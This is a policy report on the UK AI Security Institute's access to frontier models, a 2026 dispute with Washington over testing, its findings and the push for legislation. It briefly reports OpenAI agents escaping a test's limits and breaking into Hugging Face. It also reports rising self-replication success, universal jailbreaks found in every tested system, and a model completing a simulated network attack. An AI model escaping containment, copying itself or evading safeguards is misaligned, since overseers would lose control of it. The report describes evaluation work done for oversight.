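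A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, train it further and study its internal workings. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the AI Security Institute has tested the hacking skills of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It appears never to have held the weights of a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

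Whether testers use an interface or hold the model's weights affects how secure their access is, as well as how deep it goes. When they use an interface, the model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can cut off access at any time. Testers who held the weights could keep working during a dispute. As far as outsiders know, companies have always been able to cut off the institute's access to the most capable closed models.

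### From promise to delivery

In June 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised Sunak "early or priority access" to their models, without specifying whether British testers would see them before the public did. The nine companies' agreement at Bletchley did cover testing before release, but neither promise was legally binding.

When Hogarth reported in February 2024 that pre-release testing had begun, he named neither the companies nor the models. He did say what the tests would cover:

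- misuse, meaning how far a model helps attackers with chemical, biological or cyber weapons;
- effects on individuals and society;
- autonomous systems, including whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI;
- the strength of a model's safeguards.

The same report included praise for the new institute from Hassabis, Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Two months later Politico reported that most of the companies had not given the institute the access they had promised. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for the pre-release testing that was supposed to be a focus of its work. They considered this a breach of the Bletchley agreement and wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

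Hogarth and the MPs could both be right, because pre-release testing had begun once one company handed over one model, even if the others were still withholding theirs. But anyone who read only the February report would have thought the Bletchley agreement was working, when half a year after the summit it was only partly working.

The public evidence of access improved later in 2024, after NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The US institute planned to work closely with the British one in advising the two companies on safety improvements. The two institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Britain had been dealing with both companies for well over a year by then. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that American involvement helped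 turn a political promise into routine practice.

By 2025 the institute had working relationships with the three companies that had made the first promise. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which its specialists attack a model's safeguards and tell the developer what they find. The institute also signed a new memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Such a memorandum records what the two parties intend to do and is not normally legally binding.

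It is hard to say how complete this coverage was, because the government will not publish a list. After Google DeepMind let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied on 14 January that he would not provide a "running commentary" on which models the institute could test, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said the institute aimed to publish results where it could.

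On 20 May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with" all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic's Mythos. "Engaged with" is a looser claim than "tested". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a firmer claim from 16 June, when a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release.

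These statements are good evidence that the institute had regular pre-release access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by 2026. The evidence for xAI and Meta is much weaker. Parliament has had some trouble checking for itself. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a Commons committee complained to the institute's director that MPs had asked for a meeting in July, had heard nothing definite until September, and were then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting.

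### Why a company can refuse

The institute is a directorate within government and has no statutory powers of its own. When DSIT set it up, the department justified government testing partly on the ground that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency, but it gave the institute no means of requiring developers to submit to one. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute relies on companies' goodwill to share models, and only legislation could let it compel them.

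Companies benefit from cooperating with the institute. Its red team finds weaknesses that developers would rather hear about privately, and developers worried about helping someone build a weapon have good reason to want testers with access to official secrets. This incentive is weaker when a test might delay a profitable release, and it does not protect the institute's access when someone else tells the developer to refuse.

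Conservative and Labour governments have both discussed replacing voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. Under Sunak, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* made a case for eventually placing targeted, binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Labour's promises went further. According to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, Peter Kyle said as technology secretary that Labour would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, and the government also promised to make the institute a statutory body. The group complained that the commitments were still voluntary.

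In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, did not repeat the promise or mention the institute in her answer, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) gives in full. She called AI the defining opportunity of the generation and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

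On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, again asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, because OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test that July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She put the question to Narayan, who by then was AI minister and attended Cabinet, in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and gave him a fortnight to reply.

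### The dispute of September and October 2026

American officials had been taking more control over new models for months. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May the government made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and revised its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access to both.

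The controls came up in the Lords debate in which the minister boasted of the institute's early access. The next speaker pointed out that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The US government had lifted the controls by 30 June. Kumari reported that Fable 5 could then be released more widely, while Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

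That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from two offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later made the request about Britain. By August, officials were choosing which organisations could use the two companies' restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people who had spoken to CNBC disagreed.

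Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. Only approved partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the Mythos models to find weaknesses in their own systems, received the release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, following the *Financial Times*, reported that similar American organisations had received the model, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro also reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. That is consistent with the MPs' complaint of 2024 only if Anthropic was already cooperating then.

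The Cabinet Office answered that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave the same example in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his explanation that Anthropic had made clear on release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". On this account, Anthropic had not singled Britain out. De Zoete added that the institute spoke to Anthropic and other developers every day.

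He also wrote, as Mint reported, that the institute's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This seems to mean that the institute can follow the frontier without testing every model on it. The argument has some merit, since rival companies tend to reach similar abilities at about the same time, and Astra was as good a choice as any for one test. But safeguards and unexpected behaviours differ from one model to the next. The AI Security Institute regards repeated evaluations as essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time, and leaving out a version of Mythos interrupts one such series of evaluations.

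In LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain had to be able to examine what other countries were developing to protect itself and regulate properly. He cited the institute, by its old name, as an example of the best kind of guardrail. On 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York, during a trip he was using to promote a leading role for the institute in global AI safety.

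Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared a model with partners abroad, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

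Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". That wording suggests the company was waiting for permission, although Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

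According to press reports, the request was for American testers to go first, after which the British could follow. This would explain how the institute tested Astra before release even though the official described a policy covering every new model, since the Americans may have finished with Astra early enough. The request could still do harm, because companies release models quickly and a British test that has to wait for an American one may start after the model is already in use, when the developer has less reason to delay anything because of the results.

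The British government played the matter down in public, saying that it was still working closely with Washington and the companies, but lobbied in private. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had withdrawn its request, so American developers could again give Britain early access. Narayan credited the reversal to talks at the United Nations and King Charles's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* noted that neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies had immediately responded to requests for comment.

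Narayan made the announcement the next day, in a speech at Imperial College London. The institute's scientists, he said, were now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Accounts of what had changed differ:

- NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carried Bloomberg's report, described the reversal of a policy that had required White House approval first.
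- Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for every testing body outside the United States.
- Narayan said that ministers had been working to "retain" access, as though Britain had never lost it.

Most headlines went further than the established facts. The institute did not get one of Anthropic's models before its release, and a British official confirmed that the White House had asked two companies to delay the institute's access to other models. The Indian Express, which carried Reuters' report, noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Nobody has shown that the institute lost access to models it was already testing, or that OpenAI refused it anything.

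The recovery is also less well documented than it looks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* stories. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, and Narayan did not say that it had since received the model. He named only a Google model, while the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the *Telegraph* was right, those two companies were free to share their models again, but in mid-October there was only the minister's word that they would.

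When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the settlement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome would be. He was still very confident, based on the conversations he had had, that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

### A shortage of leverage

Pessimists claimed, among other things, that governments cannot hire or understand technical experts, and this episode does not support that claim. The American official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and did not complain that British tests were shallow or that British testers were careless with secrets. OpenAI had let the institute test its most powerful model about three weeks before the story broke, and Anthropic kept working with the institute on Mythos 5 while withholding Mythos 5.1. A less skilled institute would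 presumably have had more trouble winning support from ministers or the companies for restoring its access.

The episode partly supports the claim that governments cannot bind powerful companies, because Britain could not bind them, though the United States could. In June the United States used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying two models, and in September a request seems to have been enough. Rationalists writing in 2022 tended to picture governments on one side and companies on the other, but in this case a company that had cooperated with British testers for about two years did what its own government wanted instead.

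Access looks more like the history of nuclear weapons that one of Soares's readers described, in which a powerful state succeeds at a hard task when it has leverage and sees the task as in its own interest. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but most frontier models are built by companies that answer to the US government, and an excellent laboratory in London does not change that. Hiring improved with practice, but this problem will not.

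The episode's significance is less clear. One model went untested and, if the Telegraph was right, the request lasted weeks. The British government, with no legal power and no frontier company under its sole control, persuaded a reluctant White House to change its mind. That shows a kind of state capacity, though diplomatic rather than technical. The outcome still depended on the goodwill of one administration, which had given Anthropic an hour and a half in June.

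MPs concluded that Britain needed a law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already asked for an AI bill in September, and in November the Commons business committee set out what one might contain. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

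The committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. The institute would supply the technical evidence. ControlAI would rather make the institute the regulator. That would combine expertise and authority, but developers might show less to a body that could punish them for what it found. The institute's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the companies being open with it.

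Neither design would have secured access to Mythos 5.1. A regulator can threaten to keep an untested model off the British market, but Anthropic was not offering this one to anybody in Britain. The threat could work on models that companies want to sell there, such as Astra or Gemini, because a British law would give developers a commercial reason to allow testing. It might even help a developer argue with Washington. If Washington still forbade the company to share the model, Britain would have to either do without it or accept it untested.

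Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested making the institute less dependent on early access. It would help British firms that test AI, using Inspect as a common standard, and take on research that does not need a company's permission, such as ways to verify what an AI system is doing and to trace an agent's actions. Narayan had also mentioned verification in his October speech. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against stretching the technical staff too thin, and their plan would not give ministers a way to find out what an unreleased model can do.

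By the end of November the government had not made access compulsory. Burnham planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risk. In the meantime, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models.

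## What have the institute's tests changed?

By late 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier models and could measure how fast they were improving. How anyone used the measurements is harder to establish. The institute has no power over companies and does not set policy, so a test has an effect only when a developer or a minister decides to act on it. Either may have other reasons to act, and both gain from crediting the institute, since developers look responsible and ministers can show a return on public money.

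### What the institute found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results, mostly on models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-security tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% success, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success, mid-2025 |
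| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts with PhDs, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks, in which a model tries to copy itself | 5% success, 2023 | 60% success, 2025 |

The institute also measured the length of cyber-security tasks that models can complete, using a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Experts estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, and the institute worked out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

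In one of the institute's studies, non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that they were almost five times more likely to do so, but odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the other group did, less than three times as many. The two measures are close only when success is rare. The institute scored the protocols against a checklist and verified only some of them in a laboratory.

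Despite the self-replication figure, the institute thought that current models would probably fail to copy themselves outside the laboratory, because they struggle to obtain and keep computing power. It had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

Companies' safeguards improved over the same period. The institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, in one model. They needed several hours for a model released six months later, about 40 times the effort. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

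### What developers repaired

In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the government worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", but he did not name a model, a vulnerability or a fix.

His claim is plausible. A company that lets the institute attack its safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, presumably wants to repair what the attacks expose. Officials also have a good reason to be vague, because a published description of a jailbreak would help people misuse any model with the same fault. Outsiders therefore have to trust that most of the repairs were made.

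The 40-fold improvement is a comparison of two models and applies only to certain kinds of malicious request, so it does not show how much credit the institute deserves. Transformer reported that the institute attributed differences between companies' safeguards mainly to how much effort and money each company had spent. Isolating the effect of the institute's testing would require comparing the models it attacked before release with similar models it did not attack, and the government will not publish a list of either.

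Repairs also help less with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can repair a closed model after launch, but it cannot recall copies of an open one that people have already downloaded. The AI Security Institute cited estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. A dangerous ability that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps behind safeguards may therefore appear in an open model, with weaker protection, less than a year later.

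Postponing a release would be a larger change than repairing a fault, and Narayan did not claim that the institute had caused a postponement. The prominent delays of 2026 had other causes. Washington restricted Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before starting pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on a new model. He wanted better safety measures in place first, and he presented the delay as the company's own decision. OpenAI had also delayed work on its models.

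Amodei asked Congress for powers that the British institute lacks. He wanted the US government to be able to halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, and he wanted Congress to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors.

A developer may have quietly postponed a launch after a private warning from the institute. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* would be unlikely to show this, because it focuses on models that companies released.

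### From a test of Mythos to a letter to businesses

In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the hacking-capable model that later caused trouble over access. In one test, the preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives only a rough success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The result still showed that the model could complete the attack, which is what a defender most needs to know. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model did better with more computing power, so further gains were likely. It also reported the institute's caution that testers had given the model explicit instructions and access to the system, which a real attacker would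 first have to gain.

On 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced the model, the technology secretary and the security minister published an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, wrote that the institute had found Mythos substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. They asked every company to:

- discuss cyber risk at its next board meeting, if the board had not done so recently;
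- obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections;
- sign up for early warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks.

The ministers' letter is the best-documented effect of any of the institute's tests, because the ministers gave the test result as a reason for writing. But the test changed the urgency of their advice more than its content. They described the steps as "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats", and the letter did not require anyone to take them.

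Companies would probably have received some warning without the institute. Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do, and the ministers also mentioned that OpenAI had expanded its cyber programme the night before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had written separately in the *Financial Times* to urge organisations to raise their defences. The institute added an independent check. A company that sells AI benefits when people think its product is powerful, so with only Anthropic's announcement to rely on, ministers would have had to decide how much of it was marketing.

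The ministers were less careful than their scientists when they wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", down from eight. The eight-month figure described the length of cyber-security tasks that models could complete, but a reader of the letter could easily take it to cover everything AI does. In a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the eight-month rate and 8-fold at the four-month rate. The ministers were right that progress was speeding up. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that by February the institute's estimate for cyber tasks had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models since then had improved faster still.

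A week is fast for a government, although a letter is one of the quickest things it can produce. In May, Leung told The New York Times that she lost sleep over "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" that must respond to it.

### The letter of 29 November

Ministers wrote the April letter, but on 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham themselves. Their letter was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement, the successor builds another, and so on. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much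 more capable systems.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, described the evidence they gave:

- In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks. In February the share had been below 1%.
- The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
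- In September, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, those agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, not counting shares.

Anthropic had not recorded any fully automated development of a new model. De Zoete and Burnikell argued that partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. Companies also increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments might therefore not learn what a model can do until long after the company has come to depend on it.

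The last point is awkward for the institute because its best-known work is testing models shortly before their public release. By then, a company may have been using the model for months to build the next one.

The directors presented their conclusion as a judgement they could not prove. They wrote that progress could slow because of shortages of computing power or new training data, or because models struggle to interpret ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments. In April the institute had checked a company's claims with its own test, but in November it was largely interpreting numbers that companies had chosen to share. Its staff were well placed to judge those numbers, but the government had no independent way to confirm them.

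### What Burnham did with it

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He read them the directors' conclusion. According to 10 Downing Street, he wanted an international agreement on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
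2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hoped the G20 countries would adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. De Zoete and Burnikell had already said their draft standards would be voluntary.

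It is tempting to read all this as the result of one letter, but several other things were pushing Burnham the same way:

- In September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI in the Commons. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI would threaten human survival within ten years at more than 10%.
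- At his first Labour conference as leader, as Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported, he promised to put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency.
- In November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and the governor of the Bank of England called for more international cooperation on testing models.
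- On 28 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, said that a cyber attack had forced it to take services offline. Burnham later said that attackers had probably used AI tools. The same day he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis.

The G20 plan was therefore older than the letter. The directors dated the letter the day before the hearing, and Downing Street put it online about ten minutes after announcing Burnham's measures. Burnham had also been talking to the institute in the preceding days. The government seems to have prepared the letter and the announcement together, with the letter as supporting evidence.

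The institute still probably had some influence. According to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. The writer Tom Ough thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to make him take AI seriously, and added that "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". The attack explains the part of Burnham's statement about hacking, but not why he spent so much of the hearing on AI systems that build their successors, a subject on which the institute had just briefed him. When he repeated this difficult idea to MPs, he included the caveat that the institute remained "highly uncertain".

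His measures changed how the government organises itself and what it will ask of other countries, but they required nothing of AI companies.

### Do the tests give companies cover?

Critics had argued against this kind of arrangement long before Burnham's statement. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) announced a paper in *Science* by 25 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The experts asked governments to require rigorous risk assessments with enforceable consequences instead of relying on voluntary or vaguely specified evaluations. They also wanted developers to produce safety cases, already used in aviation, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause harm.

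A safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under the British arrangement, the institute has to find a danger, and a company may release its model if the institute finds none or if the company disagrees. Under the scientists' proposal, the company would have to show that the model is safe before releasing it. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right that nobody has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, no company could make a convincing safety case for such a system.

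The more cynical complaint is that voluntary tests protect companies' reputations. A developer can say that government scientists examined its model, and customers may take this to mean that the model passed. The institute does not certify models, and it has no published score below which a model fails. The complaint is harder to dismiss because the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested and companies sold those systems anyway. Narayan's promise that testing leads to repairs before wide use may strengthen customers' false impression.

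The institute is also a poor source of cover because it has told the public that all the safeguards it examined have weaknesses, and it published a review of Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. A company that wanted only a reassuring label could find a more lenient tester. The complaint about cover is strongest when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which proposed a separate AI regulator, concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in that case.

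The AI Security Institute answers this question partly by describing its job. It says the government set it up to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its parent department said the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to recommend policy. On this view, governments need independent evidence before they can write sensible rules, and a body that both tested models and argued for rules would find its evidence harder to defend.

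Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, used history to make a stronger version of the argument. Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

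His example is a better argument for having the institute than for delaying legislation. The institute has far more experts than the four mill inspectors, but unlike them it has no law to enforce. By late November its own directors had conceded much of the critics' point. Inc. Russia reported that they told Burnham that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits.

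### The bill promised in 2024

After winning the 2024 election, Labour promised in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, to seek legislation on the companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, ministers had not introduced such a bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It recommended several kinds of law together, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

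According to Breese, Narayan had said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even a real ban on training in Britain would not help much, since most leading models come from companies in the United States and China. Developers could train a dangerous model abroad and sell it to British users without breaking the rule Narayan described. Narayan was more open to new law in his speech of 12 October, when he said the government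 would "legislate wherever necessary".

Ministers then tried a less direct route through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. In mid-October the government proposed a new clause on AI. According to Smith (2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

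Smith objected that MPs and peers would have little time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on foreign models and should not risk annoying their makers. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The British delays occurred without a law like the one she was criticising, so the 7% figure does not show what effect the clause would have. The European figure suggests that stricter rules might add to the delays, although the two markets differ in other ways.

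The bill was still not law on 30 November. 10 Downing Street promised that the government would pass it, and said the bill would bring data centres into scope and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not mention powers over AI developers. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers planned another amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether the new rules should also cover the government's own services.

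## What happened to the British and American institutes when governments changed?

Sunak launched AISI at Bletchley Park and lost the general election eight months later, in July 2024. Keir Starmer's Labour government inherited the institute, and Burnham inherited it from Starmer in July 2026. The two letters that best show its influence, to businesses in April 2026 and to Burnham that November, both came after Sunak had left office. A testing body is worth much more if it outlasts the interest of the politician who backed it, because companies will go on releasing models after every election.

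The US institute faced a harder test. President Biden's administration founded it in the same month as Britain's, and Biden left office 14 months later. His successor, Donald Trump, quickly revoked the executive order it was based on. Both institutes still exist under new names, and neither has its own law to protect it.

### What Labour kept and what it dropped

Labour came to power promising to make AISI a statutory body, so the handover tested whether a new government would neglect Sunak's project, not how it would fare under a hostile one. Starmer's government did not neglect it. AISI published its first pre-release evaluations, jointly with its American counterpart, four and five months after the election.

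On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers concluded that the institute would avoid questions of free speech and algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness in AI systems' decisions.

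Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, found in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials. It had also removed mentions of unequal outcomes, harm to individual welfare and public accountability. She wrote that the technology secretary had questioned whether the institute's staff should research freedom of expression, bias or discrimination. She thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump's priorities, since both countries had just refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The timing is consistent with that view but does not prove the motive, and Britain dropped the word "safety" almost four months before the Americans did.

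Her stronger claim is that both institutes now work only on security risks. She defines AI security as protecting models and infrastructure from external threats and malicious actors, and AI safety as covering the full range of intended and unintended risks to systems, individuals and society. By those definitions, AISI went on doing a good deal of safety work after the renaming:

- In March 2025, less than a month later, the AI Security Institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.
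- In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety, which concerns how well society's institutions and infrastructure cope with AI.
- In December 2025 its researchers reported that training models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51% more persuasive and systematically less accurate. The institute also found that nearly one in ten people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week.
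- Its new partnership with Google DeepMind covered ways of monitoring the reasoning that models write out, the emotional effects of AI on its users, and AI's impact on economic activity.
- In April 2026 Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, described the institute's methods for evaluating alignment.

Little of this concerns outside attackers. The clearest loss is research on bias, discrimination and free expression, though AISI may already have had little capacity for it. Chowdhury, its specialist in social harms, left while Sunak was still prime minister.

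### A new home and more money

Burnham reorganised the government as soon as he took office. On 21 July 2026 he closed DSIT, which was little more than three years old. He moved AISI, which had already outlasted the government that founded it, into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under Narayan.

Such moves usually slow a public body down for a while, and this one also put AISI's hiring exceptions at risk. The Civil Service Commission had negotiated them with DSIT, so the new office presumably had to take them over or ask for its own. But the move gave AISI a shorter route to the prime minister. Four months later, he read its directors' conclusions aloud to MPs.

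On 24 October the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. That emergency made the funding easy to justify, but it can't have prompted it, because ministers were about to include the money in a budget on 28 October. The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

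AISI's budget is hard to follow from year to year because Sunak's £100 million also had to cover other work. By 2026 the institute was advertising a budget of £66 million a year. AFP did not report how many years the new £120 million would cover. It would raise the annual budget by about 60%, to £106 million, if spread over three years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one.

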